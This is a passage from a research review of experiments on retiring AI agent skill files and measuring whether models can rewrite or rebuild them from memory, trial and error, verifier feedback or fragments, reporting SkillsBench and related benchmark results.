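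The remaining skills may also have hidden a loss, because the agent could have found some of the missing content in them. SkillsBench tasks come with more than two skills on average, and the 18 removed skills came from 17 tasks, so nearly every affected task lost only one.

Deleting the skills chosen by the gain rule also did no detectable harm, even though the agent hadn't internalized most of them. This version of the rule counted a run as a pass only if it satisfied every checklist item. For 28 of the 31 skills, no run did so with or without the skill, so both pass rates were zero. Yet the agent averaged 0.555 on capability items without these skills and did better with them. The test supports the claim that deleting the 18 skills did little harm, but it doesn't show that U is better than the gain at choosing what to delete.

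Some of the 19.1-point loss may also reflect how SkillsBench grades answers. Zhang and Long found three tasks where the skill contained a grading requirement or a definition that the instructions left out. On the earthquake task, for instance, the grader accepts only a distance calculated with a particular map projection.

### What the unaided score misses

A skill can count as internalized while the model still lacks part of it. Suppose a test of the reporting skill has eight capability items and, on every run, the agent satisfies all of them except the rounding rule. The skill's U is 7/8, or 0.875, above the threshold. Deleting the skill would then remove the rounding rule, the one item the company couldn't expect a model to know. Only 11.8 percent of the 844 skills had a perfect U. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a high threshold and reversible retirement.

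U also counts only items about completing the task, but much of a skill's value can lie in how the work gets done. Shaposhnikov and colleagues scored completion and method separately. With skills, Claude Opus 4.8's score for completing tasks rose from 93.3 to 97.5 out of 100, while its score for following the skills' conventions rose from 59.8 to 88.0. For example, without the skill that gives a new command name for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the agent kept using the old command.

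Rules that matter only in unusual situations are even easier to miss. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) gives the example of a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. A newer model may be able to start the stream without it, so the skill will seem unnecessary in tests where the user has permission. Those tests don't show what the agent does when the user lacks permission.

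In *Beyond Gain*, Qwen3.6-27B judged its own work. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash re-mark 444 unaided runs, and the two judges agreed on the retirement verdict for 91.4 percent of them, with no sign that Qwen scored its own work too generously. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash wasn't fully independent, because it had written the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 also checked 99 items from skills near the threshold and found that 9 percent of the full marks it could assess lacked support. Wang and colleagues estimate that such errors raise U by about 0.1 near the threshold, so a skill measured at 0.8 may really be at 0.7. These errors affect which skills they deleted but not the measured effect on reward, because SkillsBench rewards come from the benchmark's own checks.

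All four models have openly available weights, and three belong to the Qwen family. Verdicts differ so much between models that the 26.4 percent figure can't be applied to the strongest commercial systems. Some of the researchers work at EverMind, which builds long-term memory for AI agents and maintains SkillCorpus, the public collection from which the study drew its skills. EverMind therefore has an interest in methods for managing such collections, though it's not obvious whether that interest would favour retiring more skills or fewer. Others can check the analysis using the released item scores.

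A high U on a suitable task is good evidence that the tested capability survives deletion, but a low U is much weaker evidence that it's gone. The agent has up to 40 turns per attempt and can run commands and test its own work, but as in SkillsBench's unaided runs, nobody tells it that anything is missing.

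## Asking the model to write the deleted skill again

The easiest way to replace a deleted skill is to ask the model to write a new one. If the model already knows what the file contained, it should be able to reproduce most of it in a few minutes. Researchers have tested this by giving agents model-written skills and measuring the agents' scores, and by comparing the text of such skills item by item with an expert's version.

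### Agents that wrote their own skills

On SkillsBench, Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills and then attempt tasks using only those skills. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent receives the task without the expert's skills; its only skill is Anthropic's skill-creator, which guides it through writing new ones. It reads the task instruction, explores the container as needed, and writes one or more skills without solving the task. In the second session, an agent with an empty context attempts the task using these skills.

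| Agent | No skill (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Expert's skills (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 | −0.45 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 | −0.57 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 | −0.46 |

Self-written skills lowered the three scores by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points, while the expert's skills raised them by 18.2, 19.7 and 24.8. All three recovery fractions are negative, so these agents would have done better without a replacement for the deleted file.

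Small differences between the conditions don't explain the drop. Claude Code worked at a higher effort setting with its own skills than without any, which should have helped it, if anything. The self-written condition is missing 3 of 261 runs for each of the first two agents and 8 for Gemini CLI. Even if they all count as failures, they account for at most 1.1 points of the drop for each of the first two agents and 3.1 for Gemini CLI. The agents could also read the exact task the skill was for, an advantage that someone recreating a deleted file may lack.

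The size of the drop has changed a lot between versions of the benchmark. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports that in an earlier version, self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below no skill on average. The gain from expert skills hardly changed, from 16.2 points in the earlier version (Huang, 2026, *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*) to 16.6 now. The two results for self-written skills may cover different agents, so they aren't strictly comparable, but such a large change suggests that the result depends heavily on how the agents write and receive their skills.

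### Why the scores fell below the unaided level

Scores fell when models used skills they had written themselves, though one might expect a model that knew nothing about a skill's subject to write a useless skill and leave the score unchanged. To find out why scores fell, Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs, which they picked mainly because the conditions gave very different results.

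In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't list, read or mention the skills, so their content didn't affect whether it passed. Gemini CLI's records omit tool output, so Li and colleagues had to infer from its behaviour whether it had looked at the skills.

Claude Code wrote its skills and attempted the task within a single trial, and writing the skill sometimes interfered with the task. On a task that required exporting a 3D model, it produced and checked a correct file during the writing session. But it had been instructed not to solve the task, so it left the file in a temporary folder, and the trial ended while it was still writing the skill. Claude Code passes this task both with the expert's skill and with no skill.

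Some self-written skills were also wrong. One task asks for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The agent wrote a skill stating that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, with a script to convert them. In two runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The expert's skill warns against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier ten days later to also accept the millimetre reading, so these two failures may be due more to the grading than to the skill.

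The clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task about stopping a web page from shifting as it loads, which Claude Code passed with its own skill and failed with the expert's. The first session had taken place inside that task's container, and the agent had listed the faulty components, the elements the verifier checks and an order for fixing them. The skill amounted to an answer key for that one task, so this wasn't a case of recovered expertise either.

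The audit doesn't fully account for the drop with Codex and Gemini CLI. These agents wrote their skills in advance, so writing couldn't take time away from the task, and an unopened skill shouldn't change the score. If agents read their skills in a sixth of all runs, as in the audit, and failed every one of those runs, the score would fall by about 8 points for Codex (a sixth of 46.8) and 6 points for Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues measured larger drops of 11.3 and 11.5 points. Either agents read their skills more often in the runs that weren't audited, which is quite possible given the small sample, or something in the set-up lowered the scores regardless of what the skills contained. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much expert knowledge the models lack.

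### Putting the model's skill directly into the prompt

Huang's experiment avoids two of these problems. A coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data-science work: cleaning data, writing database queries, statistical analysis and reporting. It could research the subject first, and nobody edited the result. Huang then placed the whole skill at the start of the prompt, so the models being tested didn't have to find it or spend time writing it. Nine model configurations attempted each of 56 tasks three times, answering in a single reply each time. Huang counted a task as passed if at least two of the three answers were correct.

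The models passed 68.3 percent of tasks without a skill and 67.5 percent with a data-science skill written by the model. Huang also tried an irrelevant skill of the same length, about setting up office supplies, and the models passed 66.9 percent. The data-science skills beat the office-supply skill by 0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.2 to +3.4, so the test did not detect any benefit from the model-written skills over unrelated text. But they also did much less harm than the model-written skills in SkillsBench, which is another reason to suspect that the procedure there caused much of the harm.

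The effect varied by type of work. For database queries and reporting, the models already passed 88.9 and 97.6 percent of tasks without the skills, which added about 2 points. For data cleaning, the skill lowered the pass rate from 57.1 to 50.8 percent. In one case, the task required filling in missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value forward, and the model followed the notes. Adding a sentence that gave the task priority over the skill fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which the skill had turned a pass into a failure, but it also caused 8 new failures and undid the skill's benefit in 4 cases where it had helped.

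The company in the earlier example could have the same trouble if it asked a model to rewrite its reporting skill. The model would probably put an ordinary rounding convention where the 500-dollar rule had been, and state it as confidently as the rest. An agent with no skill might follow a manager's remark about rounding, but one with the rewritten skill might follow the skill instead.

Huang didn't test any expert-written skills, so it's unclear whether a good one would help on these tasks. Only 17 of the 56 tasks had unaided pass rates between 30 and 80 percent, where a change is easiest to see, and the experiment could miss an average effect of 1 to 3 points. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are older than those in SkillsBench.

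### Model-written skills that helped

The best evidence for model-written skills comes from *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks and 22 skills. Each skill has two versions, one adapted by hand from public sources and one drafted by a leading language model. Thirteen models attempted the tasks with each version and with no skill, in a single reply and without tools.

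GPT 5.4 passed every test in 47.6 percent of attempts without a skill, 49.0 percent with the handcrafted version and 50.1 percent with the drafted one. The drafted version beat the handcrafted one for 12 of the 13 models. Belikova and colleagues take this as a sign that automated writing can match expert knowledge.

But the handcrafted skills were easy to match. The average pass rate across the 13 models was 34.1 percent without a skill, 34.1 percent with the handcrafted skills and 36.8 percent with the drafted ones. Deleting the handcrafted skills would therefore not have lowered the average pass rate, and there was no expert advantage for a model to recover. For GPT 5.4, the recovery fraction is 2.5 / 1.4, or about 1.8, which is high only because the original gain was so small.

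The handcrafted database skill is also narrower than the drafted version. It covers only how to turn an unfamiliar database into structured data. The drafted version is a broad reference on queries, speed and software libraries, which makes it more likely to be relevant to a varied set of tasks. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, and tasks drafted by a model may require the same conventional knowledge that a model would put in a skill.

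The advantage shrinks when partial success counts. Measured by the share of tests passed, GPT 5.4 scored 81.6 percent without a skill, 79.4 percent with the handcrafted version and 77.5 percent with the drafted one. Most of the models also used skills drafted by a different model. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, raised its full-pass rate from 19.4 to 24.0 percent with the drafted skills, but it may have learned something from the larger model that wrote them.

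Models can also write skills from records of earlier runs. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* found that these skills improved performance in 75 percent of its pairings. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), self-written skills changed scores by −2.56 or +0.44 points on average, depending on how often the agent updated them. Such skills draw on an agent's earlier attempts at the work, so they are not evidence of what a model can write from memory.

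### Comparing the model's version with the expert's

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* compares the texts directly to find which parts of a skill a model failed to write, which test scores can't show.

The experimenters took one expert skill for each of the 87 SkillsBench tasks and summarised its topic in a sentence. Each of six models then wrote ten skills from that sentence and a target length, without seeing the expert's document. These ten skills are a sample of the model's prior, which is the experimenters' term for what a model brings to a topic by itself.

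Next, they split the expert's skills into 6,605 items. An item is a heading, a list entry, a paragraph, a block of code, a table or the file's header. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether each self-written skill contained the same content as each item. Different wording counted as a match if the meaning was the same, but a shared filename or number was not enough. An item that appears in none of the ten self-written skills lies outside the prior.

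The model would probably include the instruction to group sales by region in all ten versions of the reporting skill it writes, but leave out the 500-dollar rounding rule every time.

An item can be missing from all ten versions by chance. If a model includes it one time in ten, this happens about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). So the experimenters had GPT-5.6-Luna write thirty more versions of every skill and checked how often each item appeared.

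| Number of the first ten versions that contain the item | Items | Share of all items | Average share of the next thirty versions that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,757 | 42% | 1.1% |
| One to nine | 2,584 | 39% | 39.6% |
| All ten | 1,264 | 19% | 95.1% |

Asking this model again therefore brings back very little of what it left out at first. An average of 1.1 percent over thirty versions is 0.33 appearances per item, so at least about two thirds of the 2,757 items never appeared in any of the thirty. Items in the middle group, however, appear in about two of every five versions, so someone who merged many versions would recover much of this content, along with any mistakes the model made.

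Using a different model doesn't help much. On average, 82 percent of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's. If the models' gaps were unrelated, that figure would be 48 percent. The six models wrote ten versions each, and 1,866 of the experts' items, or 28 percent, appeared in none of them. Unrelated gaps would leave only about 75 such items. Together, the sixty versions cover 72 percent of the experts' items, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna's ten.

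This is more agreement than *Beyond Gain* might lead one to expect, since models in its experiments often differed in which skills they could do without. But those experiments measured task success, and two models that would leave the same advice out of a written guide may not perform equally well without it.

The counts, including the figure of 2,757, would change with another judge. When judging whether each of 1,800 sampled items was outside the prior, GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with GPT-5.6-Luna 88.9 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 86.0 percent of the time. Disagreement on this scale seems unlikely to explain the difference between 1.1 and 95.1 percent.

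### Deleting text the model would or wouldn't have written

The model's versions might lack content outside the prior because that content doesn't matter, which the deletion test mentioned earlier was able to check. The experimenters made two shortened copies of each expert skill. One copy lost only items outside the prior, and the other lost only items that at least one self-written version contained. They removed the same number of words from each copy, between 22 and 24 percent of the text on average, and left scripts and reference files in place. GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol then ran every task once with each copy and once with the full skill.

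| Change in pass rate (points) | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6.1-Sol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted text outside the prior | −5.7 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| Deleted other text | +2.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Difference | −8.0 | −2.3 | −5.2 |

This is what we would expect if agents can supply the common content themselves but not the rest. It is also more direct evidence about deletion than the text comparison, because the agents were working on real tasks and had good reason to use whatever they knew.

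However, with only 87 tasks and one run each, a single task is worth 1.15 points, so the difference between the two deletions is a net seven tasks for GPT-5.6-Luna and two for GPT-6.1-Sol. Across repeated runs of the whole benchmark with the original skills, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If GPT-6.1-Sol varies about as much, the difference between two single runs, averaged over both models, also has a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 points (3.9 × √2 for one model, divided by √2 for averaging over two). An average difference of 5.2 points or more in either direction would then occur by chance almost one time in five.

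On its own, this test would be weak evidence, but a separate experiment by the same group supports it. In that experiment, models rewrote skills thirty times and lost some items. Restoring the lost items that were outside the prior recovered more of the pass rate than restoring the other lost items.

Agents may also neglect this content even when they have the skill file. The experimenters marked every item outside the prior in the original skills and added a note asking the agent to copy the marked items into its plan as written. Pass rates rose for all six models, by 1.1 to 12.6 points and by 4.8 on average. Because the comparison was with unmarked skills, some of the improvement may have come from highlighting text at all, whichever items were marked. But if agents do tend to overlook these items, the loss from deleting them understates how much they help an agent that uses them properly.

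### Knowing something without writing it down

A self-written skill may omit an item that the model could produce if asked. Each version had to be about as long as the expert's document, roughly 1,000 words for GPT-5.6-Luna, and a document that short leaves out most of what its writer knows about the subject. A general guide to flood risk, for instance, might not mention the Log-Pearson Type III distribution even if the model could name it. The experimenters never asked the models about individual items, so we don't know what share of the 2,757 items GPT-5.6-Luna could have produced.

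A model would almost certainly fail to produce some other items however it was asked, such as an instruction to run a bundled script with an arbitrary name. Losing that instruction matters little when someone deletes the whole folder, because the script is deleted too. The count of items outside the prior therefore includes both expert knowledge and details that matter only while the rest of the folder exists.

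The deletion test narrows the first possibility somewhat. If the agents had known the missing content and the tasks had led them to recall it, removing it from the file shouldn't have lowered their pass rate. The drop, to the extent that it is real, suggests that the agents lack some of this knowledge or at least don't recall it during an ordinary attempt. As with the unaided runs in SkillsBench, the test can't show whether feedback or a well-chosen question would have elicited it.

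The opposite mistake is to treat something a model looked up as something it remembered. GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol could search the web while writing their skills, and the other four models could not. SkillsBench is public, so a search could have led to the expert's own file. The 1,264 items that appeared in all ten versions are therefore less convincing as evidence of what GPT-5.6-Luna remembers. The model also left out 2,757 items even though it could have searched for them, which makes their absence more striking.

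On a set of 55 medical-calculation skills, search brought the wording of GPT-5.6-Luna's versions slightly closer to that of the expert's. The distance was 1.44 without search and 1.36 with it, on a scale where 1 is the typical distance between two self-written versions. On SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 left out 2,924 items with every tool switched off, slightly fewer than the 3,019 that GPT-6.1-Sol left out with the web available. A model that knows only a skill's topic may not know what to search for.

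## Rebuilding a skill by trial and error

A model that can't recall what a deleted skill contained may still discover it by working on the task and reading the results. The agents in SkillsBench's unaided runs had no such chance. Experiments that do allow it mostly follow the same loop:

1. The agent attempts the task, with no skill or with a first draft.
2. It reads the error messages, its own output and any report from a verifier.
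3. It writes a skill or revises the draft.
4. An agent with an empty context tries the task with the new version.
5. The new version stays if it beats the best one so far. Otherwise the earlier one stays, and the agent tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The second step can mislead because, as *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) points out, an agent that goes wrong while using a skill might have gone wrong in the same way without it. The last step varies between systems. Zhou and colleagues' survey of agent skills describes one system that keeps a revision only if it improves results on held-out tasks, and another that runs unit tests and can restore the old version.

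### Minecraft without the library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) used an early version of this loop, in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing programs. When a program failed, GPT-4 received the error and any message from the game, such as "I need: 7 more iron ingots". A second copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete and suggested corrections. Programs that passed went into a library for later use.

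The researchers then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't seen before, with at most 50 rounds of prompting per attempt. They tested it both with and without its library.

| Task | Rounds with library | Rounds without library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3 attempts succeeded) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
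| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

Without the library, the agent still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed 29 to 89 percent more rounds, so on these tasks the library mostly saved time. It may matter more over longer stretches of play, because in a separate test the agent without a library found few new items in the later stages.

These conditions make rebuilding easier. GPT-4 had written the library itself, so the agent was only reproducing its own earlier work, and it knew a lot about Minecraft from training. The game's error messages also helped it correct mistakes. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", read that no such item exists, and used a name it already knew to change the program to make a wooden axe.

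### Practice without a verifier

An expert's skill is harder to rebuild, especially if nobody grades the attempts. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillLearnBench*, using 100 variants of 20 tasks, 17 of which were adapted from SkillsBench. They chose variants that an agent passed in at most five of ten unaided runs, and that an agent could solve at least once with an expert's skill.

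In the self-feedback method, an agent writes a skill from the task description and one example, tries it, reviews the record of its attempt and revises the skill once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses the finished skill on every variant. Its pass rate was 10.2 percent with no skill, 31.1 percent with the agent-written skills and 74.5 percent with the expert's skill. The 31.1 percent figure is an average over the six models that wrote skills. The agent-written skills raised the pass rate by 20.9 points and the expert's skill raised it by 64.3, so the recovery fraction is 20.9 / 64.3, or about 0.33.

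Almost none of this gain came from practice. Skills that the models wrote without attempting the tasks or revising their drafts already scored 30.4 percent. The highest score for any combination of model and method, 38.8 percent, also came from unrevised skills. Self-written skills lowered scores on SkillsBench, but the score of an agent that passes only a tenth of its tasks unaided has much less room to fall.

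The effect of self-feedback varied widely by kind of work. On three office tasks, such as filling in court forms, it raised the pass rate from 0 to 53.5 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for the expert's skills. On two other tasks, sorting files and running a temperature simulation, it lowered the pass rate from 16.7 to 4.2 percent, compared with 65.0 percent for the expert's skills.

More practice didn't help either. When Zhong and colleagues ran four rounds of self-feedback on the office tasks, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. Accuracy kept rising when the agent could question a teacher who had read the expert's skill. But in the main experiment, which allowed at most two rounds of questions, teacher-guided skills averaged only 27.5 percent. The four-round result also comes from only one model and three tasks, so it is weak evidence for teaching in general.

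The skills carried over to new cases. The agent was about as accurate on variants it hadn't seen in practice as on the one it practised on, so it wasn't just recording the answer to its example.

### What a verifier adds

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets agents check their work against tests and reports much higher scores. One session of Claude Opus 4.6 writes a skill and uses it on the task. A second session of the same model, which can't see the skill or the benchmark's hidden tests, writes its own tests and reports what failed, why, and what to change. Once the output passes those tests, the benchmark's verifier runs the skill in a new environment and returns a pass or a fail. The agent gets at most five of these verdicts and at most 15 repairs based on the second session's reports.

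On 85 SkillsBench tasks, agents passed 30.6 percent with no skill, 53.5 percent with the expert's skills and 71.1 percent with the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt skills raised the pass rate by 40.5 points and the expert's by 22.9, which gives a recovery fraction of about 1.8.

However, besides its own attempts, the agent had a background document for each task. Zhang and colleagues say that these documents contained no solution procedures or hidden test information. But *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues wrote the documents themselves. The agent also had instructions to put every rule from the documents into its skill. Partial versions of the system show how much each kind of help added.

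| What the agent had | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 30.6 |
| The task and the document | 42.4 |
| The document, and up to five tries with only a pass or fail | 41.1 |
| The document, pass or fail, and the second session's test reports | 71.1 |

The document added about 12 points. Adding verdicts alone brought no detectable further gain, but scores were a further 30 points higher with the test reports. The two middle rows each come from a single run. The full system also allowed more repairs than the version with verdicts alone, so extra attempts may explain part of the 30-point difference.

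The same model wrote these reports from the task, the document and the agent's output. It could therefore make up a large part of the missing performance once it had the document and a second session to check its work.

*SkillRevise* (2026) gives the agent feedback from the benchmark's own verifier on which checks failed and what it got wrong, then lets it revise its draft skill up to three times. Using GPT-5.5, the agent passed 31 of 86 SkillsBench tasks with no skill, 35 with its first draft, 47 with one revision allowed and 53 with three. The comparison doesn't include the expert's skills, so we can't calculate a recovery fraction.

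Feedback helped only when the agent used it carefully. In a control, GPT-5.5 received feedback from the verifier, simply rewrote the skill three times, and ended up passing 33 tasks, two fewer than at the start. The agent passed 52 when the system first traced each failure to a fault in the skill, protected whatever already worked and kept the best version, even though the agent could word its revisions however it liked. The system also supplied seven general repair principles written by the researchers. Without them, the agent passed 45.

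### When feedback becomes a hint

An agent that rebuilds a skill by trial and error uses both the model's existing knowledge and feedback from the task environment. A test score reflects both, and one way to separate them is to examine what the agent could have learned from the feedback.

In the reporting skill example, the agent doesn't know the house rule, but it can think of six possibilities: rounding to the nearest 100, 500 or 1,000 dollars, either before or after adding the regions' sales. For three regions with sales of 1,300 dollars each, the six rules give only four different totals: 3,000, 3,900, 4,000 and 4,500. If the finance software only accepts or rejects the workbook, its responses can only narrow down the rules the model has supplied, and the agent may need four submissions to find the right total.

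Suppose the software instead returns "expected 4,500, received 4,000". Only one of the six rules gives 4,500, so the agent can stop guessing after a single rejection. If the message is "round each line to the nearest 500 dollars before adding", it contains the deleted rule, and the agent doesn't need to know anything about rounding conventions. Detailed feedback from a verifier can therefore act as a hint, and an agent that recovers with it may know much less than one that is told only that its answer was rejected.

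Real verifier reports often fall between these extremes. In one SkillRevise task, the agent had to speed up a shopping site. The verifier reported that checkout took 916 milliseconds, over the limit of 800, and that the checks on the other pages passed. The agent could see from this which page to fix and which to leave alone, but not how to make a page faster. That knowledge presumably came from GPT-5.5, and the revised skill passed.

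In one CoEvoSkills task, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from telescope data. It started with a standard method that looks for box-shaped dips in a star's brightness. After two versions failed the hidden tests, it switched to a method that models the dips more realistically, and passed. The verifier never named the second method, so it must have come from the model or the background document. But the verifier may have revealed slightly more than intended, because Zhang and colleagues say that the agent sees only pass or fail, yet describe it as reacting to scores of three out of four.

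The same task shows the limits of tests that a model writes for itself. In the second session, the model first accepted an answer that wasn't precise enough and later rejected a better one because it differed by 0.00002 days from the model's own, less accurate estimate.

### Lucky passes

An agent that keeps trying until it passes will sometimes pass by chance. Tan and colleagues measured how often this happens, using GPT-5.5 and the 87 tasks of SkillsBench version 1.1. Their method for revising skills labels each instruction by whether the agent followed it, so that revisions can target instructions that are wrong or ignored. It allows up to five revisions and gives the agent the same kind of verifier feedback as SkillRevise does.

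GPT-5.5 passed 39 tasks with no skill, 35 with its first draft and 59 after revision. But when the researchers ran the unchanged draft five more times, GPT-5.5 passed 51 tasks at least once, counting the original run. Repeated attempts alone could therefore produce 16 of the 24 passes gained over the first draft. The no-skill agent had only one run per task, so the difference between 39 and 59 also overstates what revision achieved.

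Tan and colleagues then ran the final skills three more times on the 52 tasks that the first draft had failed. Their own method had solved 24 of these tasks, and its skills passed 22.0 on average in the new runs. SkillRevise had solved 17, but its skills passed an average of only 7.3, barely more than the unchanged draft's 7.0. Most of SkillRevise's recoveries in this test were probably luck. Tan and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but they ran SkillRevise's released code and changed only the number of revisions it allowed.

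The main results of 2026 need to be read with this in mind, because only some come from new runs of a finished skill.

| Study | Model and tasks | Feedback | No skill (%) | Rebuilt skill (%) | Expert's skill (%) | Score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 tasks | Record of the agent's own attempt, one revision | 10.2 | 31.1 | 74.5 | New runs |
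| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, 85 SkillsBench tasks | Document, model-written tests, up to five verdicts | 30.6 | 71.1 | 53.5 | New runs |
| *SkillRevise* | GPT-5.5, 86 SkillsBench tasks | Failed checks, up to three revisions | 36.0 | 61.6 | Not tested | Best attempt |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, 87 SkillsBench tasks | Failed checks and instruction labels, up to five revisions | 44.8 | 67.8 | Not tested | Best attempt |

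The three SkillsBench rows use different versions of the benchmark, so their scores aren't comparable. Only 79 tasks appear in both the 86-task and 87-task sets, and some of those changed between versions. GPT-5.5's score without a skill differs by almost 9 points between the last two rows.

In the same three studies, the agent also practised on the task it was later tested on. A skill rebuilt this way may solve that task without restoring everything the expert's skill could do. An operator who had deleted the reporting skill would want to know whether the rebuilt one works next quarter. The variants in SkillLearnBench come closest to testing that.

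### Rewriting a tool or regaining access

If a deleted skill included a tool, the agent has to replace working code as well as instructions. Voyager's library consisted of such tools, which GPT-4 had written for itself. Without the library, the agent usually still succeeded by writing new programs.

Rewritten tools can also go beyond the originals. For the planet task, SkillsBench's experts supplied 1,096 lines of documentation and no code. The agent in CoEvoSkills produced nine Python functions totalling 142 lines, and new agents that received them passed all five test runs. But agents don't always replace deleted scripts. In SkillLearnBench, about a third of the experts' skills included scripts, while nearly all the rebuilt ones contained only instructions. An agent using those would have to rewrite any code on each run.

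Trial and error can't restore access that somebody else controls. GPT-4's Minecraft programs relied on ready-made functions for moving the character and collecting materials. It sometimes called functions that didn't exist, and calling them didn't create them. Zhang and colleagues left out a SkillsBench task on scheduling meetings because it needs authenticated access to Google Calendar and Gmail, which they couldn't reproduce reliably. An agent can write a program that sends requests to a calendar service, but the requests will fail without valid credentials.

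Trial and error is a poor way to recover credentials because each rejection reveals so little. There were only a few possible rounding rules, and each rejected total narrowed them down. But a random 128-bit access key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a failed guess rules out only one of them, without showing whether the guess was close. Guessing is just as impractical for private sales figures.

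### What rebuilding costs

An agent with unlimited attempts would eventually find any rule on a short list, so a report that an agent recovered a deleted skill means little unless it includes the number of attempts, the tokens used and the time taken. These figures also show whether deleting the skill briefly delays the work or makes it impractical.

In *SkillRevise*, a single run without a skill took an average of 36,600 tokens and about 8 minutes. Allowing up to three revisions added 56,900 tokens and 9 minutes per task. Because many tasks never passed, each additional success took about 272,000 tokens and 43 minutes. Allowing only one revision reduced this to about 171,000 tokens and 27 minutes, and still produced two thirds of the additional successes.

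If the agent saves the new skill, it doesn't have to repeat most of this work. A run with the finished skill used as many tokens as a run without one, and took less than 6 minutes.

Tan and colleagues report using 21.5 million tokens for each SkillsBench task their method recovered, about 80 times the SkillRevise figure. Much of the difference comes from how the tokens are counted. Tan and colleagues include every model call, even text the model rereads from a cache, whereas the SkillRevise figure leaves out the tokens used to write revisions. Token use also varies with the type of task. Their method used 11.9 million tokens per recovered task on SkillLearnBench and 47.1 million on software engineering.

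Rebuilding a skill takes longer than it first appears because some successes are luck. SkillRevise takes 43 minutes per additional pass, and when Tan and colleagues reran the tasks it had recovered, the skills passed only 41 percent of the time.

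## Recovering a deleted skill from hints, related skills and leftover copies

An agent that can't rebuild a deleted skill by trial and error may still find some or all of it elsewhere. The company's reporting skill could survive as a title in a catalogue, a few lines quoted in an old email, a similar skill for expense reports, or a complete copy in someone's project folder.

The more of a deleted skill an agent gets back from hints, related skills or leftover copies, the less its recovery shows about what the model knew. The same is true of detailed feedback from a verifier.

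### A title or description

A title usually adds little to what a model can write from memory. The models that wrote their own skills had a one-sentence description of each skill's topic, yet 42 percent of the experts' items appeared in none of GPT-5.6-Luna's ten versions. A title helps more if it contains the specific information the agent lacks. On the SkillsBench flood task, for example, a title that mentioned Log-Pearson Type III would have given the agents the statistical distribution they needed, and a capable model could probably do the rest of the task.

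A description can hold more, but many sk authors write very little. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,315 skills from public GitHub repositories and found that 26.4 percent had no description and 44.1 percent had either none or one shorter than 20 tokens. Even a longer description mainly tells the agent when to use the skill, while the procedure is in the body. Nobody seems to have measured how well agents perform with only the description of a deleted skill.

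### Restoring part of the text

The best evidence on fragments comes from *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, where models first damaged expert skills by rewriting them. Each of six models received a skill and its topic and was told to find problems and improve the text. It then kept rewriting its own latest version, for a total of thirty rewrites, without seeing a task or a test result. When agents running the same models used the rewritten skills on SkillsBench, their average pass rate fell from 40.2 to 25.7 percent. About half of the drop came with the first rewrite.

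After thirty rounds of rewriting, the SkillsBench skills had lost 81 percent of the items that appear in none of the ten versions a model wrote itself, and 41 percent of the rest.

The experimenters then restored lost items, using the expert's wording. They first deleted any sentence that carried a weakened or altered version of a lost item, so the skill wouldn't contradict itself. They then built three versions of each skill from this base: one restored the items outside the prior, one restored the other lost items, and one restored both. They repeated the experiment on LogicBench, a set of logic questions, and MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, where the model reads the whole skill in its prompt. The table gives average scores in percent, with recovery fractions in brackets.

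| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Items outside the prior restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 (0.30) | 34.5 (0.61) | 35.8 (0.70) |
| LogicBench | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 (0.24) | 80.4 (0.61) | 80.6 (0.62) |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 (0.12) | 83.1 (0.40) | 84.4 (0.52) |

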